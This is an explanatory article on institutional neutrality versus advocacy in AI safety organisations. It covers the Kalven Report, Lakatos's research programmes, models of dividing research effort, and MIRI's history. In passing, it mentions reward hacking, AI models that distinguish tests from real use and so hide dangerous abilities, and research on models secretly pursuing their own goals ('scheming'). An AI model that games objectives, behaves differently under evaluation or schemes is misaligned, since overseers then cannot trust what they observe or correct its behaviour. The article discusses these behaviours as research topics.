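# Institutional neutrality and advocacy for a single research programme in AI safety organisations

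## What neutrality, advocacy and a house theory mean

Organisations that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how far to commit to one account of the problem. Some fund, hire and publish people who disagree about what could go wrong and what would help. Others settle on a single theory, recruit people who share it and campaign for it. Universities and charitable foundations have faced versions of this choice for much longer, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from debates about universities and from the philosophy of science.

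AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes mathematical theory, experiments on existing models, tests for dangerous abilities and proposals for regulation. Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, proposed counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They observed that people in the field often speak and act as if AI safety concerned only catastrophes that future systems might cause.

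*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrower idea to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed AI with general, human-level ability as a threat to humanity's existence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, also heavily shaped the field.

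Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes it from control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and warns that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), a system can meet a well-intentioned specification and still cause harm that nobody had explored, so alignment does not amount to safety. People who disagree about whether alignment is the whole problem or only part of it hold different theories even before they choose a method.

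### Institutional neutrality

Institutional neutrality means that an organisation takes no position on disputed questions and leaves its members free to take their own. The classic statement is the Kalven Committee's *Report on the University's Role in Political and Social Action* (1967). George Beadle, the president of the University of Chicago, appointed the seven-member committee of professors, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr., to set out the university's role in public controversies.

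The committee reasoned that a university exists to discover, improve and pass on knowledge. Individual teachers and students do the criticising that this involves, and the university's role is to be "the home and sponsor of critics". The university also cannot reach a collective opinion without putting pressure on members who disagree, because a vote makes the majority's view the institution's and censures the minority. The committee therefore set a heavy presumption against collective statements on the issues of the day, and against using the university's corporate activities for political or social ends, however attractive. In return, faculty and students keep the fullest freedom to act and protest as individuals, and the university owes them a forum for debate.

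The presumption has exceptions. When society, or some part of it, threatens the university's mission and its freedom of inquiry, the university has a duty to oppose the threat as an institution. The committee also recognised that a university must act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money, awards honours or joins other bodies. In rare cases, such dealings may conflict so seriously with basic social values that the university has to weigh the consequences. The economist George Stigler, a member of the committee, rejected this second exception. He wanted the university to conduct its business honourably but never use it to promote moral or political values.

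That disagreement continued after the committee's work ended. A university that says nothing about a war still has to decide what to do with its shares. During the genocide in Darfur, students who wanted Chicago to sell its holdings in companies doing business in Sudan sought out Jamie Kalven, the chairman's child, because the 1967 text still set the terms of the argument.

The doctrine applies only in part to an organisation that exists to make AI safe. The Kalven Committee argued for neutrality on the grounds that a university is a community only for teaching and research, unlike a club, a trade association or a lobby. An AI safety charity may well be a lobby. Its donors gave because they think AI is dangerous, and nobody expects it to be neutral about that. It can still be neutral about which danger to address first, or which line of research will work.

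The exception for threats to the mission also becomes broader in AI safety. At Chicago it covered attacks on free inquiry, such as the legislative investigations of the 1940s and 1950s. If the mission is to prevent an AI catastrophe, a bill in parliament, a company's new model or a research trend can each look like a threat to it, so the exception permits almost any statement.

Institutions can also abuse neutrality by using it to avoid difficult questions. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, reported complaints that the Chicago Principles, a later statement on free expression whose drafters had consulted the Kalven text, let administrators do this. An AI safety funder could do the same by never saying which approaches its experts consider hopeless.

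### Research programmes and house theories

The 1967 committee was concerned with politics. The most useful concept for understanding commitment to a scientific theory is the research programme, which comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos argued that we should judge research programmes rather than single hypotheses. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members do not give up, a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise freely, and a set of methods for solving problems. In Newtonian physics, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonians keep these laws and check their assumptions about, say, atmospheric refraction, or calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the disturbance.

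Suppose a research programme's hard core and auxiliary hypotheses together imply an observation. If the observation fails to appear, the hard core and the auxiliary hypotheses cannot all be true, but logic alone does not show which are false. Members of the programme agree in advance to blame the auxiliary hypotheses.

That policy can protect a great theory through a difficult period, but also a bad theory indefinitely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos distinguished the two cases by looking at the whole sequence of revisions. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and if some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned on time after his death. A programme is degenerating if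 its members revise it only to fit facts already known, or if its new predictions keep failing. Either judgement applies to a particular period and can be reversed later.

Suppose an AI safety organisation takes as its hard core an influential argument, summarised by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, that more capable systems will increasingly pursue long-range goals without supervision, and that those goals will tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of human flourishing. Its auxiliary hypotheses then concern how capable a system must be before the tendency appears and which kinds of training bring it out. If its researchers look for the tendency in current models and do not find it, they can reply that it appears only in more capable ones. This reply is progressive if they specify the capability level and the behaviour in advance and later models behave as predicted. It is degenerating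 if they move the threshold after every failed search. Believers in gradual engineering can protect their own hard core in the same way, by treating each serious accident as a fault that the next version will fix.

A house theory is a research programme whose account of the problem an organisation treats as settled when it hires, funds and publishes. Advocacy is using an organisation's money, staff or name to win support for a research programme or a policy. The two often go together, but a laboratory can work on its house theory for years without campaigning for it, and an organisation with no house theory can lobby for more safety research of every kind.

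In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos saw nothing wrong with a group of brilliant scientists putting everything they could into a favourite programme, as long as they kept extending it progressively. He expected rival teams to do the same. He even allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, provided they did not deny its poor record. But he thought journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money, so they would mostly have to work in private.

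Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and chief opponent, saw a dilemma here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as still unanswered. If funders act on the verdict "degenerating", they will end some programmes that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on it, the verdict has no force. A case from Lakatos's own circle supports Feyerabend. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active collaboration, judged that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

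Purely mathematical work needs another test, since it predicts no observations. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, is one such programme in AI safety. Lakatos judged such programmes by the problems their members solve. In his view, a programme degenerates when its members end up solving only problems that they created while trying to solve the original one. He criticised Rudolf Carnap on these grounds. Carnap had set out to show how facts partly confirm scientific theories but, according to Lakatos, finished with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

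In Lakatos's account, research teams pursue a programme they believe in, and journals and foundations judge it. A single AI safety organisation can do research, publish it and make grants, in which case the people who believe in the programme also judge it.

### Four decisions

An organisation can be neutral in one part of its work and partisan in another. The University of Chicago kept the parts separate by leaving the criteria for academic appointments to another committee, which a later president appointed in 1970. The university publishes that committee's work as the *Shils Report*. For AI safety organisations, four decisions matter most.

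| Decision | Neutral practice | Partisan practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it funds | Pays for work on rival theories, with reviewers from more than one school | Pays for work that takes the house theory as its starting point |
| Whom it hires | Judges ability and lets views on the theory vary | Requires agreement, or strongly prefers it |
| What it publishes | Releases findings whichever way they point | Holds back or plays down findings that hurt the house theory |
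| What it says in its own name | Takes no position and lets staff speak for themselves | Signs open letters, lobbies and campaigns |

The Larkfield Institute, an invented example, has forty researchers and a grants budget. Its grants panel includes reviewers from four rival schools and regularly funds projects that Larkfield's own staff think misguided. However, its recruiters interview only people who accept the claim that current training methods will produce uncontrollable systems. Its researchers may publish anything, and two of them have published a long critique of that claim. The director has called, in Larkfield's name, for a ban on training larger models. Larkfield is therefore neutral as a funder and publisher but partisan as an employer and campaigner. Readers could mistake it for a pluralist foundation if they saw only its list of grants, or for a pressure group if they saw only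 its press releases.

The decisions also affect one another. Freedom to publish protects little dissent if recruiters have already rejected the dissenters. A prominent public campaign changes who applies for a job or a grant, even if the selection panel is fair. Some funders try to limit their own influence by regranting, which means giving money to several people who each decide independently where it goes. If the funder picks only regrantors who share its views, the money will spread less widely than one would expect from the number of regrantors.

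The fourth decision also has a grey area. FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech, describes institutional neutrality as leaving social and political questions to students and faculty, and it lists a college leader who wants to speak personally as one of the hard cases. In a small institute with a famous founder, outsiders may not distinguish the founder's personal views from the institute's.

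### One organisation and a whole field

The range of views across a field does not determine the range inside each organisation. For example, a field might have five competing theories and five organisations with twenty researchers each. If each organisation adopts a different theory, every theory has twenty adherents. The same is true if each organisation employs four adherents of every theory. A survey of the hundred researchers would give identical results in both cases, although their daily work would be very different.

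In the field of single-theory organisations, researchers meet opposing views mainly in print and at conferences, and if one organisation closes, every adherent of its theory loses their job. In the mixed field, researchers debate opposing views within every organisation, but no theory has more than four people working on it in one place, which may be too few to develop it very far. Economists and philosophers have modelled how best to divide research effort, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about the problem.

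Neutral rules do not guarantee variety. Five organisations could all hire without regard to doctrine and still end up with eighty of their hundred researchers holding one theory, because they recruit from the same training courses and depend on the same donor. The field would then be vulnerable to correlated error, where many people or projects make the same mistake because they rely on the same assumption or funder. The usual defence is a portfolio, a deliberate spread of money or staff across approaches that could fail for different reasons. The number of approaches does not show whether those reasons differ. For example, ten safety methods that assume researchers can tell when a model is deceiving them will all fail if that assumption is wrong.

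### Why the choice is hard in AI safety

In a mature science, an organisation could back the theory with the best record, but AI safety has no agreed theory. Differences in values do not explain its disputes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out step by step the opposing arguments of computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly accept the same current facts. They disagree about whether engineers can keep AI controllable by improving its guardrails as it develops, or whether lasting safety would require software that never has a bug.

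There is also no agreed test of success, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a method has prevented, and the substitutes are weak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the standard tests, found that only 38% of them explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. An organisation that wanted to apply Lakatos's test to its own house theory would therefore have few clear results to use.

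Concentrated funding and high stakes make it harder to choose between neutrality and advocacy. A few funders pay for much of the independent work, so one funder's house theory can become the field's. People who think disaster is near regard even-handedness as a waste of the remaining time, while people who doubt the prevailing theory see the same stakes as a reason to support more than one research programme. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

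## The arguments for a range of views and for a single programme

Researchers who each choose the most promising approach can leave their community worse off than if some of them had chosen another. *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), illustrates this with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure and build models. They all agree that any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so nobody builds models. They have not found the structure, because only a model-builder could have done so.

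Kitcher also distinguished believing an idea from pursuing it. A chemist may think the photographs are more promising and still build models, because many colleagues are already studying photographs. Similarly, an organisation can fund work on a theory that its staff think is probably wrong.

### Dividing ten researchers between two approaches

Suppose ten researchers are trying to make advanced AI safe and can work on approach A or approach B. A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. They are never both right, so there is a 0.1 chance that neither is. Each person working on the right approach independently has a 30% chance of finding the solution, so n people working on it succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^n. People working on a wrong approach never succeed.

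If all ten work on A, their chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 0.58. If six work on A and four on B, the chance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^6) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^4), or 0.76. The split does better because each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. The tenth person on A raises the community's chance by less than one percentage point, while the first person on B raises it by nine points.

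Kitcher worked out the best split for cases of this kind. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that A and B are right, N the number of researchers and n the number working on A. Let k measure how quickly an approach responds to extra people; in the example k is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The community's chance of success is then

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

At the best split, moving a little effort from one approach to the other gains nothing, so the last bit of effort must be worth the same on both:

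p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n))

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For the ten researchers this comes to 5.97, so six should work on A. The tenth researcher would do more good on A than alone on B only if A were more than about 25 times as likely to be right as B. With only two researchers, both should work on A. Dividing effort makes more sense when the community is large, when the approaches respond quickly to extra people, and when they are about equally promising.

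The split also protects the community if it has misjudged the approaches. If B is right with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.3, ten people working on A succeed with probability 0.29, half of what they expected. If they split six and four, they still succeed with probability 0.72.

But some kinds of work produce nothing until the team is large enough. If each approach needs at least eight people to succeed, teams of six and four will both fail.

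| Situation | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| A is right with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| The two probabilities are the wrong way round | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| A 0.6 and B 0.3, but neither works with fewer than eight people | 0.58 | 0 |

With sixteen researchers, the community could put eight on each approach and succeed with probability 0.85, against 0.60 if all sixteen worked on approach A. Kitcher modelled this case with a curve in which a method's chance of success rises slowly as researchers are added, then steeply, and then levels off. If the whole workforce could join a single method before its curve levelled off, everyone should work on the better method. Supporters of a range of programmes and supporters of a single programme therefore disagree partly about how many people a programme needs.

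Kitcher then asked how a community could reach a good split with nobody in charge, and thought that ambition might produce one. If researchers want a prize, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it, some will leave a crowded approach for an emptier one. In the example, they settle into a split of eight on A and two on B, a split that succeeds with probability 0.72. This works only if the prize goes to whoever turns out to be right. If a funder pays people to work on the theory it already favours, a researcher who moves to B loses that income and gains only a small chance of being right later.

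Kitcher's calculation assumes that everyone recognises a correct answer when it arrives, which AI safety researchers cannot count on. Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes his work with Ryan Muldoon on the models of Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the models' behaviour so much that the models cannot show that competition for priority produces the best division of labour.

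Kitcher's argument is also about a whole community, and it does not imply that each organisation should divide its staff. If fifty people elsewhere already work on A, an institute of ten does the most good by putting all ten on B, even if its director thinks A is twice as likely to be right.

### When researchers share results too quickly

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) models researchers who, unlike Kitcher's, change their minds as they work. In one example, four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with a well-understood old one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it better try it out, and the other two stay with the old treatment. The new treatment really is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it.

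When the four share their results, all of their probabilities fall below a half, with the most optimistic researcher's falling to 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, their probability would have stayed at about 0.56, and the trials would have continued.

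Zollman simulated larger groups in the same position. Each member uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates that opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Zollman compared three communication networks. In a cycle, members form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. A wheel is a ring with one member who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, groups in a cycle found the better treatment most often and those in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. A run of bad luck with the better treatment discourages everyone at once in a complete network, but in a cycle it discourages only a few people, and others continue the trials that could correct the mistake.

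Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) develops the idea through the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial explanation returned only in the 1980s. Whether the study's wide circulation caused the delay is disputed. Zollman also found that extreme initial opinions can substitute for restricted communication, because researchers abandon them slowly and so test both treatments for longer. But in a passage reproduced in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warned that isolated researchers with extreme opinions disagree for too long, and that the group does worse than with either isolation or extreme opinions alone.

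These results held in only a small range of cases. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with larger differences, larger groups and different amounts of data. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original difference, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average, while the cycle always reached it but took 1,977.

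Restricting communication therefore helped only when researchers were few, samples were small and the rival theories were almost equally successful. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues preferred other remedies, such as having researchers keep investigating both theories and requiring more evidence before treating a question as settled. In the abstract of the paper's 2016 preprint, they called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". They also cited simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which well-connected groups were better at resisting members who tried to win the others over to a fixed view.

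Zollman has since accepted, in the review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), that variety helps with hard problems but matters little for easy ones, which people can mostly solve alone. Several laboratory experiments in which people searched for good solutions to puzzles also found that limiting information sometimes improves a group's results. The drawbacks are slower agreement and, with some methods, lasting polarisation.

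AI safety looks more like a hard problem than an easy one, since the community is fairly small and has few clear results for comparing its theories. In the simulations, however, every trial is a success or a failure that everyone interprets the same way, whereas AI safety researchers often disagree about what an experiment showed. The safest practical lesson from Rosenstock and colleagues is that some people should keep working on the less popular theory and everyone should be able to see the results. An institute committed to one theory could supply some of those people, as long as it publishes its results.

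### The dispute over the landscape model

Other models cover research with many possible approaches instead of two. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a field of research as an unmapped landscape, where high ground stands for the approaches most worth pursuing. Some scientists follow others' paths, and some explore where nobody has been. In the simulations, it would have been best for everyone to explore, although one might expect a mixture to do best, with explorers finding promising areas and followers working them thoroughly.

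Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind these conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the work. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible modelling choices and built another landscape in which a mixture of explorers and followers did better, under somewhat restricted conditions. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in a different programming language, but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could greatly change the results.

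A funder that cited one of these simulations to support its grants would be relying on details that nobody has matched to a real field. The models are more useful for showing that the answer depends on how many people an approach needs, how hard it is to tell good approaches from bad ones, and how quickly people have to decide.

### What a single theory can cost

In Zollman's simulations the researchers start with random opinions, but the staff of a real organisation may share errors from the start. Shared errors can also develop later, even if everyone reasons well. Zollman's review describes a game in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag in private and then announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three people announce red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles,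 which cancels out the fourth person's evidence, and the next two announcements tip the balance slightly towards red. The fourth person says red, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever they draw. A few early draws can therefore lead a long line of people to agree on the wrong colour. In experiments with such games, groups did fail to use all the information they had, and people who went only by their own marbles helped those behind them. If the founder of an institute always speaks first, agreement among the staff may likewise add little to the founder's opinion.

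In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, for reasons that proved misguided. Industry meanwhile put its money into expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people. They call such episodes a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck, rather than merit, determine which goals people adopt.

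Something similar may have happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the opinions of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. If the opinions of a few people explain the surge, the number of researchers who took up the method is weak evidence that it works, even if Hendrycks is wrong about it.

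A defender of commitment can answer that unpopular ideas survive because somebody is committed to them. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for it. An institute that required a balance of opinion might have hired one supporter of drift and nineteen opponents. This is a good reason for some institutes to commit to a single programme, but not for all of them to commit to the same one.

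Researchers can also avoid work that challenges their organisation's views, so that nobody has to suppress it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. This affected which projects people were willing to start, the employee said, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may not release. That is one anonymous account of a company protecting its image, but an organisation's commitment to one theory could have the same effect. If researchers expect the director to dislike a result, they may never run the experiment, and there will be no rejected paper as evidence of the pressure.

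Colleagues who share premises find some kinds of disagreement easier. They do not have to keep reopening the basic argument, and they can criticise one another's proofs and experiments in detail. But this is little help to someone who has come to doubt the premises and whose salary depends on them.

Hiring can narrow the range of views in an organisation even if recruiters have only a mild preference. Suppose half of the applicants accept the organisation's main theory, and recruiters are twice as likely to hire an applicant who accepts it as one who doubts it. Two-thirds of the new staff will accept the theory. If the next applicants are friends of those staff and share their mix of views, the same preference raises the proportion to four-fifths in the second round of hiring, and to eight-ninths in the third if the pattern continues. AI safety organisations have practical reasons to hire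 through friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone already known than to assess a stranger.

A safety institute may reasonably ask applicants to agree with its purpose, but recruiters can start by asking whether an applicant cares about the danger and end up asking whether the applicant shares their view of what the danger is. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous but expects the harm to come from concentrated political power may fail an interview designed by people who worry about systems escaping control.

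Outsiders also learn less from an organisation that hires only like-minded people. If everyone at an institute was hired believing that disaster is likely, a minister learns little from hearing that its staff expect disaster. The minister would learn more from the same warning if the institute also hired sceptics. Transformer, whose main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reported that academics long regarded the field with suspicion. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to meeting someone who wants to recruit you to their religion. Other researchers quoted by Transformer worried that a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors had written most of the papers on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They compared the risk of over-interpretation with mistakes in research on ape language fifty years earlier. They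 wanted stricter evidence because they took the danger seriously.

Credibility also has sources other than variety of opinion. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, advocates often put private access to researchers, executives and policymakers ahead of engaging the public. Even a balanced panel of experts could make the same mistake. A campaign with one clear demand might do better with voters because its aim is easy to understand.

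### What a range of views can cost

A programme may need many people for many years before it produces anything. Team members who share assumptions can build on one another's unfinished work, and newcomers have only one set of methods to learn. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) also points out the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another. A funder that rebalanced its grants whenever expert opinion shifted might end up with researchers who had started several programmes without finishing any.

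Like the earlier case with a minimum of eight people, this argument is persuasive only if such a minimum exists. An institute of twelve that puts everyone on one approach should be able to say what a team of six could not do. A large organisation may have enough people for two programmes, and a large funder almost certainly does. A team can also go deep into problems it created itself, as Lakatos thought Carnap had.

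Commitment can help a field to coordinate, and in one case it adds variety. Suppose everyone works on programme A, and programme B needs eight people. A researcher who moves to B alone achieves nothing, so nobody moves. A laboratory head who can move eight people at once can get B started. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible. However, it also means that fewer people exercise judgement.

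Funders can coordinate without a theory of their own. Zollman's review describes exploration as a public good. Individuals explore too little because whoever tries an unpromising approach bears the burden, while everyone benefits from the result. A grantmaker can fund the missing exploration, but it will need some opinions to decide which neglected approaches deserve money.

The most urgent argument for committing to a single programme is based on short timelines. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years in the rest of the world. Few of the simulated communities that took hundreds of rounds to reach the truth would have done so before a near deadline.

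Kitcher's formula supports the argument up to a point. Suppose the ten researchers have so little time that each has only a 5% chance of finding the solution on the right approach, instead of 30%. The probability of success is now 0.24 if all ten work on A, and 0.21 if six work on A and four on B. Successes are so rare that people on the same approach hardly duplicate one another's, so each should work where success is most likely. But if the community has ranked A and B the wrong way round, the probability is 0.12 with all ten on A and 0.19 with the split. Compared with the split, putting everyone on A raises the chance of success by about three percentage points if the estimates are right and lowers it by about seven if they are reversed. To prefer it, the community would have to be roughly 73% sure that it had ranked the two approaches correctly.

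Kitcher reached a related result for theories, as opposed to methods. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two rival theories are true, adding up to 1. Let u₁ be the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and suppose that having everyone on the false one does equal damage. Let u₂ be the smaller value of dividing the work and finding out later which theory is true, and p the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems if enough people work on it. Dividing the work is better if

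pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

Urgency raises u₁ compared with u₂, because a late answer is worth less. If the theories are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.45, the right-hand side is a tenth of u₁, and dividing the work will often be better. At 0.8 and 0.2 it is six-tenths of u₁, and concentrating the work is usually better. A short deadline therefore justifies committing to one theory only if there are also good grounds for preferring it. The deadline may also be part of the house theory, and if it is wrong, the mistake would affect every project the organisation had rushed.

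A declared theory also makes an organisation easier to hold to account. Donors know what they are paying for, and if the programme fails, its leaders cannot easily deny having backed it, whereas a funder with forty unrelated grants can usually point to one that went well. But declaring a theory adds little accountability unless the organisation also says what would count against it and someone outside its staff checks. A pluralist funder can make comparable commitments by publishing its reasons for each grant, with forecasts, and later reporting how many came true.

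### Speaking out and staying silent

The last argument for commitment is moral. People who believe that a technology may kill everyone seem to have a duty to say so, and an institution that keeps quiet to stay neutral may be misleading the public. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau applied this argument to people who join AI companies to make them safer. They wrote that many of these people think the current race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. They argued that these people should say so publicly, and that those with influence should press their companies to let staff speak without retaliation.

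They gave three reasons against staying silent. Silence prevents the public and other experts from learning how widespread the concern is. It almost guarantees that the company's influence will partly change the person who keeps quiet. It also hides people who join for money or status, because nobody can tell them apart from those who joined out of concern.

An employee might reply that a ban is politically impossible, and that publicly calling for one would use up the trust needed to win smaller improvements inside the company. This may be true in some cases, but outsiders cannot check. They see only that a safety researcher works at the company and does not object, and whatever the reason for the silence, they may reasonably conclude that the researcher finds the work acceptable.

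Individuals can speak publicly without the institution taking a position, which was the Kalven Committee's solution for universities. This works less well if staff need permission to speak, or if journalists ask only the director. An organisation can also publish the spread of its staff's opinions. The invented Larkfield Institute could poll its forty researchers anonymously and report that, say, twenty-six support a ban on larger models, nine oppose it and five are undecided. A minister would learn more from those figures than from a statement in Larkfield's name, and the nine opponents would not appear to support the ban. If the researchers answered before they heard the director's view, the poll would also avoid the problem in the marble game.

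An organisation can take sides without realising it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against "presuming value-neutrality", or presenting goals as purely technical when they involve political, social or ethical choices. They also describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same term overlook that they want different things. They are criticising the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as the main goal of AI research, but a safety funder could make both mistakes. A funder that invites proposals for making general AI safe, even if it treats every method impartially, has already assumed that such systems are a coherent goal and that someone will build them. It therefore excludes researchers who want to prevent their construction or who think the concept is confused.

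Selection rules can also favour one side. If a funder asks every applicant for measurable results within a year, people who run experiments on existing models will do better than mathematicians, even if nobody on the panel has expressed a view about mathematics. OpenAI's review of papers appears to have worked similarly. A former researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its drawbacks.

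Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still support pluralism. They recommend specific goals, several approaches to each, and the inclusion of more disciplines and communities in discussions about which goals to pursue. For a funder, that would mean stating the assumptions behind a call for proposals and letting people who reject those assumptions compete for some of the money.

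## The Singularity Institute and MIRI, from an open platform to one theory and then a campaign

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on AI safety for longer than almost any other organisation and has changed its main activity several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. When Yudkowsky began to study how to make such a system friendly to people, he decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment.

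From about 2006 to 2012 the institute did little technical research. Its staff wrote for the public, taught methods of clear thinking and organised conferences, hoping to build a community that would take threats to humanity's existence seriously. It also gave a platform to people who thought its central theory was mistaken, and funded one of them.

### Summits, a debate and OpenCog

The institute's Singularity Summits were public conferences on the future of technology. Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), spoke at them despite disagreeing with the hosts. In a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies, he praised the institute for consistently welcoming speakers whose views differed sharply from its own community's.

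In late 2008 Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson at length, on a blog where both wrote, about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought that a single system might improve its own design so quickly that it would outstrip the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson expected many teams to trade improvements, so that growth would speed up across the economy and no project would get far ahead. Neither persuaded the other. In 2013 MIRI published the exchange as a book, including Hanson's side in full.

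In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from software that Novamente had developed. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research, but he directed only OpenCog. Other people ran the rest of the research, and occasional talks about working in a more unified way came to nothing. The institute and Goertzel worked together less after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar, and the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel later gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. He called the arrangement perfectly ordinary for a small start-up.

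Yudkowsky gave a different account in online comments. When someone called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute, he objected that Goertzel had never drawn a salary there and had long opposed its ideas. He wrote that the only connection was that Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund one of Goertzel's projects. A reader asked why Goertzel had then held the title of Director of Research, and Yudkowsky was willing to call it Emerson's mistake. He also listed the episode among the institute's failed attempts to gain credibility. By his account, some people would not support an organisation that wrote no code and others complained that he had no academic credentials, but funding OpenCog and appointing a professor changed nothing.

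The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on what the arrangement meant. If Yudkowsky was right about the motive, the institute funded a rival approach mainly for the sake of its own reputation. In that case, ending the support removed little disagreement from the institute's own research, since a funder can pay for dissent without letting it influence the rest of its work.

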